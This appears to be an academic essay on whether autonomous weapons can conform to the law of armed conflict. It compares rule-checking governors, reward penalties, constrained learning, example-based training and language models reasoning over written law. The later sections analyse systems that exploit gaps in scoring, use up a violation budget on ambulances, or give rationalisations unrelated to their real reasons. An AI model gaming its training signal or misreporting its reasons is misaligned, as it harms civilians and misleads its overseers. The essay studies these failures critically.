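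Learned systems in general are no longer as "notoriously brittle" as Schieman described them when ChatGPT was new. He said they were good at cases between those they had trained on, but poor at new tasks or even small changes of context. Current large models carry out many tasks for which nobody specifically trained them. They can sort images by a category described in words, and they can read a rule and apply it to an unfamiliar case. A weapon built on such a model could be given the law in writing, so we can no longer assume that a learned system has no explicit representation of the rules. Schieman allowed for this, since he expected that larger networks might develop new abilities. His doubt about what causes a system's behaviour remains, because giving the system a written rule does not guarantee that the rule controls what it does. A small model that fits on board a drone may also lack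 the abilities of a large one in a data centre.

### An unmarked vehicle near a strike site

Schieman illustrates the conflict between rules with a case from counter-insurgency. Under the First Geneva Convention, the red cross and red crescent identify medical staff and vehicles. Rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may fire, have often allowed attacks on unmarked civilian vehicles that seemed to be giving life-saving care, on the grounds that they carried no emblem. Insurgents also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a fight. But the emblem is meant to protect the wounded, and wounded people may have been inside.

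A missing emblem does not make a vehicle a lawful target. The emblem helps the other side recognise what it must not attack. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Article 35 of the First Convention protects transports of the wounded without mentioning the emblem, and Article 41 of the Protocol protects an incapacitated fighter who abstains from hostile acts, whatever he is riding in.

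Recognizing a lawful target can be very hard without reflection. Russia and Ukraine are both short of equipment, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood 2026) notes that both have used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults. The same model of van could therefore be doing any of these jobs.

Suppose a white van without an emblem drives up an hour after an air strike on a group of fighters. Two men get out and load something long, wrapped in a blanket. It could be a wounded man or a machine gun.

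To judge whether a weapon conforms to the law here, testers first need to know the lawful answer. If the van is only collecting the wounded, nobody may attack it. If it is collecting machine guns for further fighting, its use makes it a military objective. If it is doing both, the answer is disputed, because lawyers disagree about whether wounded fighters count in the proportionality calculation. Testers also can't grade the weapon just by checking afterwards what was under the blanket. Attackers must verify a target as far as is feasible, so the lawfulness of an attack depends partly on what they could have found out. An attack on a van full of guns could be unlawful if the attacker had no good reason to think they were there.

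Even where the cargo is plainly visible, a high score can be misleading. If 950 of 1,000 recordings of unmarked vans show men loading weapons and 50 show men loading casualties, a system that has learned only "no emblem, so attack" gives the lawful answer 95 percent of the time but attacks the wounded in all 50 of the other cases. In a district where half of the vans carry casualties, the same system would be right only half the time, because its rule matches the law only when a van carries weapons.

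A system that followed the rule would hold its fire because the people in the van were wounded. Testers could check for this by showing it pairs of recordings. One pair would differ only in whether the men load a casualty or a gun into the van, and another only in the van's colour. The system's response should change in the first pair and stay the same in the second.

All the difficulties about rules come up at once. The rules of engagement permit a specific action, while the Conventions protect a general class of people. Someone has to interpret "feasible" and "incapacitated", and the agent has to know that a local permission cannot set aside a treaty prohibition. Many human soldiers would not meet this standard. A private who fires at the van because his orders allow it may never have thought about the Conventions.

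If only people can comply with the law, the case depends on what the commander knew and did when he sent the weapon to the strike site. He needs to know how it responds to unmarked vehicles, whether local people are likely to use them to evacuate casualties, and whether anyone can call off an attack. If he knows that it fires at every unmarked van and that villagers collect their wounded in vans, he has failed in his duty of precaution, even if every van it hit that day was carrying guns. He could instead restrict it to tanks, move it to an area with no civilian traffic, or have an operator watch and intervene. None of these measures requires the weapon to recognize a wounded man, but they will let some vans carrying machine guns get away.

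### Soldiers as autonomous weapons

Corn argues that soldiers have always been autonomous weapons, in the sense that they make their own decisions about killing and no amount of training can guarantee that those decisions will be lawful. Armies may legally use them because commanders can presume that training and responsible command will keep their judgement within the law. Corn calls this "compliance confidence". In his view, states should not field an autonomous weapon until they can show that it gives at least as much confidence as a soldier does, but they don't have to eliminate all risk of a violation, because nobody requires that of soldiers.

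This is a good answer to the objection that a weapon might one day make a terrible mistake, since the same is true of every recruit, but it is a weaker answer to a demand for rule-following. Corn attributes confidence in soldiers to the fact that they learn to put orders before instinct, absorb their unit's culture, and remain under their commanders' influence. Armies therefore trust soldiers partly because they think they know why soldiers behave as they do. For weapons, he would rely instead on validation before fielding.

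He would require more confidence in a weapon than in a soldier. Commanders in the field can do very little to influence an autonomous weapon's judgement, so they depend on what developers and reviewers did earlier. He also thinks defects are harder to find in people than in software, which experts should be able to debug with much greater certainty. His example of a person they could not debug is Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, the US soldier who massacred Afghan villagers in Kandahar province in 2012.

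For learned systems, that second reason is weaker than it looked in 2016. Debugging works best when an engineer can find the faulty instruction, but a learned system has parameters instead of such instructions. Its defects can be as hidden as a soldier's. It is easier to study than a soldier in one respect, because testers can run the same software through many thousands of simulated encounters.

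Corn wants more confidence, but not stricter rules. A weapon that replaces soldiers in close combat would have to distinguish targets in a split second. It would not need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage as carefully as a staff planning an air strike, because soldiers in close combat cannot do that either. This comparison may be too generous to the weapon. Soldiers decide quickly partly because waiting could get them killed. The Protocol requires feasible precautions, and a machine can feasibly wait longer for a better look because waiting endangers only its hardware. The same rule could therefore demand more of people who use a robot than of soldiers.

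### Whether a weapon must understand the people it sees

Human Rights Watch and the philosopher Robert Sparrow have argued that a machine cannot respect the duty of distinction because it cannot read people's intentions. Sparrow gives the example of surrender. He thinks recognising surrender means recognising an intention, because the signs of surrender vary with the place and the unit.

Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that the law mostly depends on outward acts. According to the ICRC's commentary on Article 41, soldiers normally show that they intend to surrender by laying down their arms and raising their hands, an aircrew by waggling the wings, and a ship by lowering its flag. A soldier who has privately decided to give up but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target, while one with his hands up is protected even if the other side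 suspects a trick. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and under the ICRC's guidance this also depends mainly on what they do, such as firing at the enemy or bringing ammunition to the front line. Heller concludes that much of distinction consists of recognising objects and behaviour, which machines do well and will get better at.

If conformity is the standard, a good part of the objection no longer applies, because a system that reliably recognises raised hands and white flags will spare most people who surrender, whether or not it understands what surrender is. But this covers only clear signals. An unconscious man gives no signal, and from the air he may look much like a sniper lying in wait. Wood, who is generally sympathetic to autonomous weapons, stresses that Article 41 also protects people whom the attacker should have recognised as out of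 the fight, whatever the attacker believed. In his view, attackers must either be able to recognise that an enemy is incapacitated or be able to attack only enemies who clearly are not.

Heller accepts that understanding sometimes matters. He discusses an example from Human Rights Watch in which two children play with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. If the guns are obviously toys, the problem is recognising objects. If she is shouting at them to put their toys down, the problem is recognising speech, and a machine may know her language when the soldier does not. But if the guns look real and her words are unclear, a human would be better than a machine at seeing that the children are playing.

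Heller then makes the example more realistic. The soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend killed, and the boys are fifteen. Such a soldier may well shoot. Heller uses the example to argue that critics compare machines with an ideal human who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions.

Heller's criticism is fair, but it proves less than he wants. Exhaustion lowers the soldier's success rate without raising the machine's. On Heller's own account, a tired soldier has an ability that often fails him, and the weapon in this example lacks that ability. To know which would kill fewer children, we would need to know how often soldiers are in that condition and how often toy guns look real.

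On proportionality, Heller concedes that machines will struggle to estimate the military advantage of a strike and to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. But he argues that soldiers are no better at it, because the test is so ambiguous that many military lawyers doubt whether people can truly apply it. He also points to easy cases, such as attacks on submarines, or on a target as important as Osama bin Laden, where only enormous civilian harm would be excessive. In the bin Laden case, though, a person rather than the machine has already judged the target's value.

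The ambiguity also makes conformity hard to test. Testers can count errors only if they know the right answers, and many proportionality judgements have no agreed answer. They could ask a panel of experienced commanders and lawyers what they would have done, and measure how often the system agreed with the majority. But that would measure agreement with that particular panel, and another army's panel might decide differently. Schieman's point about the word "reasonable" therefore matters even to people who reject his demand for rule-following.

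### Better than soldiers

According to Heller, even most critics who object to autonomous weapons because of their consequences accept that the relevant test is whether the weapons could comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, complain that nobody has made the comparison. They want researchers to list the mental tasks that each principle of the law involves, then establish how well soldiers and machines perform each task now and how much either could improve. Researchers could then identify the situations in which each does better.

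They sketch this for two cases. In the simpler one, an attacker sees a civilian truck loaded with building supplies in an area where enemy forces operate. To spare it, he has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that it carries building material rather than ammunition. The harder case comes from Afghanistan, where women were cutting grass with metal sickles in a place where US forces had earlier come under attack. Soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, and took the women for men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them. The soldiers killed one of them and wounded four others, all between six and seventeen years old.

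Trabucco and Heller link this to psychological research. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and doing several things at once all make people worse at identifying what they see. In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces destroyed 27 of the 35 tanks and armoured vehicles they lost.

A machine would have real advantages. It would not be tired or afraid, and carrying a gun would not make it expect to see guns. But the evidence on both sides is too thin to settle the argument. The Gulf War figure is a share of losses, and it is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed so few American vehicles. It does not measure how often US crews misidentified the vehicles they looked at.

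Trabucco and Heller cite a security system for doorways and turnstiles that can identify the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95 percent accuracy. That figure leaves out false alarms. If a similar system in a village detected 95 percent of armed people but also wrongly reported a weapon on 5 percent of unarmed people, then among 1,000 villagers, 20 of them armed, it would flag 19 armed people and 49 unarmed ones. Nearly three quarters of those flagged would have no weapon. Trabucco and Heller call their own analysis impressionistic and rank judgement as the skill in which machines lag furthest behind.

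It is also unclear which soldier should be the standard. Corn wants a weapon to be at least as reliable as the best-trained soldier. Some critics have proposed a competent and conscientious soldier, and Trabucco and Heller want to use soldiers as they are, who vary a great deal. Surveys of soldiers do not give an error rate for any of these, so "better than soldiers" does not yet set a number that a weapon could meet.

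Even a measured average error rate would not settle the legal question, because the duty of distinction applies to each attack. An army cannot make up for one unlawful attack by pointing to several that it avoided. Suppose a weapon kills half as many civilians by mistake as soldiers do, but always fires at men who surrender with only one hand raised because the other arm is injured. Every copy has the same fault, and once commanders know about it, they cannot lawfully use the weapon where people are likely to surrender in that way.

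The comparison between autonomous weapons and soldiers matters legally when commanders choose how to attack, because the duty of precaution covers the choice of means. Trabucco and Heller infer that a state with autonomous weapons that comply better than its soldiers would be legally required to use them. That seems right when the weapon is available and the evidence shows that it complies better in that situation. The same duty would require commanders to send soldiers where soldiers comply better, so it does not support a general preference for machines.

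For situations that a machine cannot judge, they suggest letting it attack only categories of target that are lawful beyond question. They write that this would "essentially guarantee" that it never violates distinction. The restriction would certainly help, but a uniformed soldier belongs to such a category only until he is wounded or surrenders, so someone or something must still notice when he does. It also shifts the judgement from the weapon to the people who draw up the list of categories.

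### What the human user has to assess

Wood thinks that the principle of distinction regulates how people use weapons, and that critics have misread it as a test for the weapons themselves. Article 51 bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, but that ban doesn't cover a weapon that people can direct at one in some setting, even if it would be useless in a crowded street. The law also allows some attacks that commanders know will harm civilians. Wood points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers missile-defence guns that navies have used for decades.

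If the weapon is an instrument, its inability to tell a civilian from a fighter becomes a legal objection only when someone uses the weapon where the difference matters. Wood accepts that the principle of distinction limits where, when and under what restrictions commanders may use autonomous weapons, but he denies that it can justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also treats the weapon as an instrument, but argues for tighter limits. States and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can apply the law only through people. Some rules name those people. For example, Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Commanders and combatants must therefore determine for themselves whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful. Machines may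 do some of the technical work, but a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

Heller makes almost the same point, arguing that autonomous weapons do not "decide" anything because they carry out targeting rules that people gave them. He answers the moral objection that only humans may decide to kill by saying that a human made that decision when choosing what kinds of target the machine would attack. The ICRC instead uses the shared point to insist that a human make a context-specific assessment, which is difficult because of how autonomous weapons function.

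Heller and the ICRC disagree about how specific the human decision has to be. In an earlier paper on ethics, which Heller criticises, the ICRC objected that a user who does not know the exact target, place or time cannot tie his intention to each attack. Heller answers that militaries have long accepted this uncertainty. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. Soldiers sometimes fire at a suspected position to make the enemy reveal himself, or fill an area with fire without aiming at anyone in particular.

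These examples show that an attacker need not always have an individual target in mind, but not that an attacker may leave everything open. A torpedo can look for any submarine because almost all submarines are warships. Soldiers who fire into an area know which area it is and when they are firing. An attacker who sends an autonomous weapon to spend six hours over a town looking for armed men leaves the target, the street and the time undecided, in a place full of people who are not lawful targets.

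The text of Article 57 partly supports both sides. It addresses those who "plan" an attack as well as those who decide on it, so an assessment made in advance can count. But the duty to break off an attack that turns out to be unlawful continues after launch. If a commander assesses a street at six o'clock and cannot notice at nine that a queue has formed outside a bakery, he is relying on a judgement about a different situation. For a radar station on an empty hill, three hours may make no difference. How much the user can leave open therefore depends on how quickly the facts can change and whether anything will detect the change.

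Armed forces have mostly avoided the problem by using autonomous weapons conservatively. The ICRC reports that they generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Landmines are the exception, and the results have been disastrous. The ICRC worries that swarms, loitering munitions and a wider range of targets will weaken these limits. It also points out that hacking, deception and other countermeasures make the weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

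The good record of existing systems, where there is one, is thus evidence about careful users and poor evidence for letting a weapon judge people. In a 2021 passage that Trabucco and Heller quote, the ICRC called on states to rule out autonomous attacks on human beings, because protecting civilians and those who are hors de combat requires difficult assessments in the context of a specific attack. Heller's argument about outward signs is a partial reply, stronger for a man holding a white flag than for a wounded man in the back of a van.

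Current law best fits the view of the weapon as an instrument, because it places duties on parties, commanders and combatants. Users cannot meet those duties without knowing how the weapon behaves, so they need evidence that it conforms to the law in conditions like those they expect. When conditions are unfamiliar, it also helps to know what the behaviour depends on. A commander who learns that his weapon ignores casualties and reacts only to the missing emblem knows not to send it to a village that evacuates its wounded in vans, even if it performed well elsewhere. A careful user would therefore also want evidence about what causes the weapon's behaviour, although the law does not require the weapon to follow rules in Boghossian's sense.

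## Put the law into the system by constraint, penalty or reasoning

Developers can try to make a weapon follow the law of armed conflict in several ways. They can write rules as conditions that software checks before each attack, subtract points for violations during training, train the system on examples of lawful conduct, or train a language model to read the rules and reason about them. A single weapon can combine these methods. Whichever methods they use, someone has to decide how much doubt about a target is acceptable, and that decision can be hard to find in the finished system.

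### Written constraints checked before an attack

Ronald Arkin, whose case for lawful robots Schieman was answering, also designed a way to build them. In 2009 he and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented a prototype called the "ethical governor". They built it with US Army funding and tested it on a simulated drone. They named it after James Watt's governor, a device that kept steam engines within safe limits.

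The governor is a separate piece of software between the part of the drone that proposes an attack and the parts that would carry it out. It turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility", and checks them against a stored list of constraints. Some constraints are prohibitions, such as one that blocks any attack on an identified target close to a cultural landmark. Others are obligations from the rules of engagement, such as attacking enemy convoys. The drone may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. In one simulation, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocked the attack and reported which constraint had blocked it.

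The main advantage of this design is that people can read the constraints. A military lawyer can check them before a mission, and an investigator can look up afterwards which ones applied. Programmers can add a constraint without retraining anything. The philosopher Don Howard, in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* (2023), also stresses that Arkin's robot holds its fire by default when uncertain, although another army could reverse that setting.

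Howard claims that a drone with such a governor would not have attacked the hospital in Kunduz on its own, because rules of engagement typically list the coordinates of hospitals as no-fire areas. That is plausible if somebody has loaded the right coordinates and the aircraft has an accurate fix on its target. But the crew at Kunduz believed it was firing at a different building, and a governor working from the same wrong position would have allowed the attack.

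Arkin's team openly assumed that robots would one day identify targets accurately. In a present-day weapon, a learned system would probably identify them, so the statement "this is an enemy vehicle" would start out as a probability, say 0.93. The governor accepts the statement if the probability is above a threshold that people set before the mission. With a threshold of 0.90, the weapon could attack things that have nearly a one in ten chance of being something else. The governor then applies exact logic, but this can't remove the uncertainty in its inputs.

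Turning the law into conditions also changes it slightly. The law protects a cultural landmark, whereas the governor's constraint protects everything near one, including enemy soldiers who may be lawful targets. That simplification is cautious, but others may not be. If nobody has written a constraint for enemy trucks that are rescuing flood victims, the obligation to attack convoys applies, and only the estimate of civilian harm might stop the attack. Howard accepts that nobody can write a rule for every contingency and concludes that weapons of this type suit a limited range of situations. Schieman illustrates the scale of the problem with an ordinary computer's operating system, which can take around 100 million lines of code even though a single command is very simple.

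The design also depends on people, because an operator can override the block. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for later review, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks. He also said he did not know whether the Department of Defense meant to use his design, because researchers get little or no feedback after they hand in such projects.

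### Proportionality as a formula

Proportionality is much harder to write as a condition than a no-fire area. Programmers could try something like this:

attack only if H ≤ k × A

Here H is the expected number of civilian deaths, A is the military advantage on some scale, and k is the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. H is a definite quantity, though difficult to estimate. A has no natural unit and depends on the rest of the war, since destroying a bridge achieves much less once the enemy has crossed it. Article 51 prohibits excessive harm but gives no value for k.

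Arkin's team instead used a table that set the permitted collateral damage according to the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. The governor allowed no damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The team called these values purely hypothetical and meant them only to make the demonstration run. But with any real table, somebody would still have to rate each target and decide where "medium" ends. The top level is especially doubtful as a version of the law, because it permits high damage with no upper limit, while Article 51 bans excessive harm however important the target is.

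In another simulation, the drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. It found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The software found a position from which the drone could drop a bomb without hitting either building, though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi. The governor approved the strike.

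The search behind this result starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that gives an acceptable outcome. The team assumed that a bomb had a 90 percent chance of destroying the convoy, and that a Hellfire missile had only a 20 percent chance but a far smaller blast. If the four missiles had independent chances, firing all of them would have destroyed the convoy with a probability of about 59 percent (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander might or might not think that the bomb's higher chance of success justified the risk to the taxi. The software never weighs one against the other, although Article 57 requires attackers to choose their means with a view to minimising civilian harm. Programmers could add this step, but they would need another exchange rate, this time between the chance of success and civilian lives.

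### A penalty compared with a punishment

Developers can also penalize the system during reinforcement learning for proposing unlawful attacks, so that it seldom proposes them.

The simplest model of deterrence treats a soldier as someone who calculates. He is deterred from an offence when

p × S > G

where p is the chance of being caught, S is the sanction and G is what he gains. If looting a house is worth 10 to him and the sanction would cost him 100, he is deferential to the rule only while the chance of being caught is above 10 percent. Real soldiers are less calculating than this, but the model is enough for the comparison.

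Suppose a system trains in a simulator where it scores 10 for every attack, loses 100 whenever it hits a civilian, and scores nothing if it holds its fire. If q is the chance that the target is a civilian, attacking brings an average score of 10 − 100q. Training will therefore push the system towards attacking whenever q is below 10 percent, because the average score is then positive.

The certainty of detection matters here just as it does for the soldier. If the scoring catches only half of the civilian hits, the average cost of hitting a civilian falls from 100 to 50, and the threshold rises to 20 percent. At lower rates of detection it rises quickly:

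| Share of civilian hits that the scoring catches | Average cost of a civilian hit | The system learns to attack when the chance of a civilian is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 50 | 20% |
| 25% | 25 | 40% |
| 10% | 10 | 100% |

In the last row, the penalty no longer restrains the system, because an attack earns points even if the target is almost certainly a civilian.

Developers can compensate for missed errors by raising the penalty. If they catch half of the errors and double the penalty to 200, the threshold returns to 10 percent. But this works only if the scoring misses errors at random. Suppose the simulator counts people who die in an explosion but not people who die later because the explosion destroyed their water supply. Doubling the penalty has no effect on how the system treats those later deaths, because they are never penalized. If the system loses points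 only for civilians its sensors registered before the attack, training can even encourage it to fire before it has a clear view.

A system trained with a penalty, like a person threatened with punishment, may still break the law when the gain outweighs the penalty. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use this figure to describe "AI henchmen", software agents that break the law for their users whenever it is worth the risk. A henchman may be very law-abiding in small matters, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. The system in the example is similar in that it has learned how many points it loses for hitting a civilian, and it attacks whenever it can expect to gain more.

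But a soldier can fear a court-martial right up to the moment of firing, whereas a training penalty has its whole effect before a weapon with fixed parameters reaches the battlefield. The weapon would behave the same way if its developers deleted the scoring program after training. O'Keefe and colleagues make a related point about AI agents in government, which would lack officials' fear of personal liability.

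One advantage of this difference is that a system with fixed parameters does not calculate its chances of being caught, as a soldier may before a killing in a remote village, unless training has produced that behaviour. Developers can also detect violations far more reliably than military police can, because they created the simulated people and know which of them are civilians. The disadvantage is that a mistake in the scoring becomes part of the weapon. A soldier who escaped punishment for looting still knows that looting is forbidden, but the system in the example is trained only through points and receives no such rule.

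Arkin's group also worked on an "ethical adaptor" that would change a robot's behaviour in the field according to the consequences of its actions. (Howard uses "ethical adaptor" to mean the governor.) The design drew on moral emotions, and one demonstration was about guilt. A robot that became more restrained after killing a civilian would at least not repeat the error indefinitely. But the change comes after the first death, and engineers can build the adaptor without making the robot dread anything beforehand.

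### The number that the law does not supply

The 10 percent threshold comes entirely from the developers' choice of 10 points and 100 points. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold would be 1 percent, and with a penalty of 20, it would be 50 percent. The Protocol doesn't assign a point value to a civilian's life, so whoever sets the ratio also sets the highest acceptable probability that a target is a civilian.

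This scoring can conflict with Article 50, which presumes in case of doubt that a person is a civilian. In the example, the system gains points on average by attacking men who each have a 9 percent chance of being civilians. If it attacked 100 such men, it would hit nine civilians on average and still finish 100 points ahead (1,000 − 900). A person who knew that 9 in every 100 of these targets were civilians would find it hard to deny that each man's status was in doubt.

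The article does not require certainty, however. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after the attacker has assessed the information available. A soldier who takes all feasible precautions and still mistakes a civilian for a fighter has not necessarily broken the law. So replacing the 10 percent with zero would not accurately represent Article 50. Neither the article nor the British declaration gives a percentage, and the amount of doubt allowed may depend on whether the attacker could have waited or looked again.

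Developers could bring the training closer to the article by giving the system options besides attacking or holding fire, such as moving to get a better view or passing the case to an operator. If looking again loses the system 1 point and usually settles the question, a system that would otherwise attack at 9 percent will learn to look first. This improves on a bare threshold, but the developers still have to decide how heavily to penalize delay.

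### Why a limit on average violations permits some

Developers who don't want to guess the right penalty can set a limit on violations instead. In constrained reinforcement learning, they tell the training program to find the behaviour with the highest score among those that stay below a chosen number of violations on average. A common method works with the expression

R − λ(C − d)

where R is the average score, C is the average number of violations, d is the limit and λ is the penalty per violation. The training program adjusts λ as it goes along. If C is above the limit, λ rises and violations become more expensive. If C is comfortably below it, λ falls. Developers no longer choose the price, but they do choose d.

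If violations increase the reward, training under a limit on the average violation rate can produce a system that commits as many as the limit allows. Suppose the limit is one unlawful attack per 1,000 simulated missions, and an ambulance appears in 10 of those missions. The system can attack the ambulance in one of the 10 and still meet the limit, provided it commits no other violations. Its overall violation rate is then 0.1 percent, but it attacks the ambulance in 10 percent of the missions where one appears.

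Setting d to zero would allow no expected violations, but because sensors always leave some uncertainty, the only way to meet that limit may be never to fire where a civilian could be present. In practice, developers measure violations over a finite number of simulated missions, so a result of zero means only that none occurred in those missions.

Developers can also set a separate limit for each protected group, such as ambulances or people who are surrendering, so that the system can't use up its whole budget on one of them. But they then have to list the groups in advance and write a test that recognises each one in the simulator, which is some of the same work that the governor's programmers had to do. For rules with no exceptions, they can combine the two methods and block the forbidden action outright, however many points it would earn.

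### Learning from examples of lawful conduct

Experts can also label recorded or simulated situations with the lawful response, and the system can learn from those labels in the same way it learns to tell trucks from ambulances. Nobody has to define "feasible" or "excessive", because the experts' labels reflect how they understand those words.

Howard wants to use this method for more than copying decisions. He accepts that Arkin's governor cannot deal with the full complexity of a battlefield, and he and others are working on machines that learn "habits of moral response". The idea comes from virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of rules. Parents correct and encourage children over many cases until they can respond well to new ones without a complete list of permitted acts. Howard thinks that neural networks, the adjustable models that most learned systems use, could develop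 a similarly flexible ability. He means this to supplement Arkin's rules.

Arkin objects that such learning produces a black box. The robot cannot reconstruct the steps that led to its decision or justify it, and he thinks a moral machine must at least be able to do this. Its operator also cannot reliably predict what it will do. Howard replies that people are somewhat unpredictable too, and that they rationalise their decisions after the fact when pressed for a justification. He sees no reason to demand more from robots. He adds that research on explainable AI is making progress in getting machines to produce such accounts.

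Howard's reply is more convincing about justification than about prediction. It would be unfair to reject a machine because it can't give a perfect account of its reasons, since soldiers can't either. But a rationalisation may have nothing to do with what caused the behaviour, so it is of little use to a commander deciding where to send the weapon tomorrow. Armies also limit the damage from unpredictable soldiers by putting them in units with people who have different habits and may object, whereas a thousand copies of one learned system would all share any bad habits.

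The comparison with children is imperfect because a labelled example gives the system much less to learn from than an upbringing gives a child. A child who hits his sister hears why it was wrong, sees her cry and knows that his parents are disappointed, while a labelled example contains only the situation and the correct response. That may be enough to produce the right behaviour in most cases, but Schieman's worry that the system may learn only something close to the rule applies here as well.

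The best source of examples is also unclear. Armies keep records of attacks, but those records include unlawful attacks that nobody recognised as unlawful. Soldiers' decisions not to fire often go unrecorded, although a system would need to learn restraint from them. Simulated cases avoid both problems, but they contain only what their designers thought of.

Howard addresses a different objection, that people disagree about which morality to teach. He welcomes diversity for robots in general, and suggests that health-care robots in Saudi Arabia might properly have different habits about touching patients from those in Europe. For weapons, he points to broad agreement on the law of armed conflict, since Saudi Arabia and the United States have both ratified the main principles of the Geneva Conventions.

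Lawyers who agree on the text of the law can still disagree about how to label a particular strike. Suppose five military lawyers review a recorded strike, and three call it proportionate while two call it excessive. If developers train on all five answers with the logarithmic scoring rule, the best output is a probability of 0.60 for "proportionate". A system that learns this output has captured the disagreement, but the weapon must still either attack or not, so somebody must decide whether 60 percent agreement is enough. A developer who keeps only the majority's answer has already decided that a majority is enough, and that decision is no longer visible in the data.

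### Training a language model on written principles

The methods above give the system the law as code, points or labels, but a language model can take it in as text. The model first learns to predict how a text continues by training on a vast amount of writing, and further training then shapes how it answers and acts. Several AI companies now base part of that further training on a document that sets out how the model should behave.

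Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, published a method called constitutional AI in 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices provide the score for reinforcement learning. The principles replace many of the judgements that people would otherwise make about individual answers. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a principle from the 2023 version of Claude's constitution, which favours the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". In January 2026 Anthropic replaced that list of principles with a much longer text that explains the reasons for its guidance and keeps a small number of absolute prohibitions.

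OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, whose February 2025 version told models to comply with applicable laws. In December 2024 the company described a training method called deliberative alignment, which makes more direct use of written rules. Developers first give a model a request and the relevant rules, and the model writes out its reasoning about how the rules apply before it answers. A second model grades the results, and developers keep the good ones. They then train the model on this reasoning without showing it the rules, so that it learns to recall and apply them. Finally, they train it further with reinforcement learning, using a grader that is given the rules.

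Unlike labels, reasoning examples contain the steps between the situation and the answer. For the unmarked van near the strike site, the label would be only "do not attack". An example for deliberative alignment could contain the reasoning that the long object might be a wounded man, that a wounded man is protected with or without an emblem, that the picture is inconclusive, and that the weapon should therefore hold its fire and report. A model that has learned these steps is more likely to judge correctly when the vehicle is a boat or a donkey cart. People can also change its instructions in plain language, which would suit rules of engagement that commanders revise during a campaign.

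The written reasoning may still be misleading, because a model can write a sound legal argument while something else determines its answer, just as a soldier can invent a justification after acting. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to interpret the law or merely offering a rationalisation. Testing the model on pairs of scenes that differ in one relevant fact, like those suggested for the van, could expose a rationalisation in individual cases.

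Legal reasoning cannot correct a false description of the scene either. If the image-recognition software mistakes a man's crutch for a rifle, the model may apply the law correctly to the wrong facts. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, which a small drone in its last seconds of flight may not have.

Training of this kind does not succeed every time. O'Keefe and colleagues report OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. Depending on the test, it refused 85 to 99 percent of the requests it should have refused and complied with 71 to 85 percent of the acceptable ones. Newer models may do better, but developers still have to balance the two kinds of error. That balance is harder to strike for a weapon. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents are meant for general-purpose products, and an assistant that refuses a harmless request mostly causes annoyance. A weapon that refuses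 a lawful attack may leave soldiers or civilians exposed to the enemy, so its users would press developers to reduce refusals.

### AI agents that follow the law in general

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to go beyond a company's own list of principles and build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) with a strong tendency to obey the law. Such an agent would serve its user loyally but refuse illegal actions, even when the user would benefit from them. It would find the applicable law, read it, and consult a human lawyer in hard cases, rather than rely on programmers to code each law separately.

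O'Keefe and colleagues argue that older legal scholarship underestimated this possibility because it assumed that computers could not interpret ordinary legal language. One of their examples is the law professor Ashley Deeks, who wrote in 2020 that lethal autonomous systems would be hard to engineer with legal safeguards because their programmers would have to encode all the applicable rules of armed conflict. A system that can read the rules doesn't need this encoding. In tests from 2023 that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, GPT-4 applied legal rules to given facts correctly 82 percent of the time, while language models recalled the rules correctly only 59 percent of the time. Those results are old, but the gap is a good reason to give a model the text of the law instead of relying on its memory.

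The proposal takes its idea of obedience from H. L. A. Hart, who contrasted Holmes's bad man with a person who accepts a rule as a standard for his own conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI agent could really have this attitude, but they say developers can design it to act like someone who does. The aim is for the agent to conform regardless of its chance of getting caught, which doesn't require settling whether it follows rules in Boghossian's sense. This is more demanding than imposing a penalty that the agent can weigh against the gains from breaking the law, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that current training techniques offer no strong guarantee of achieving it.

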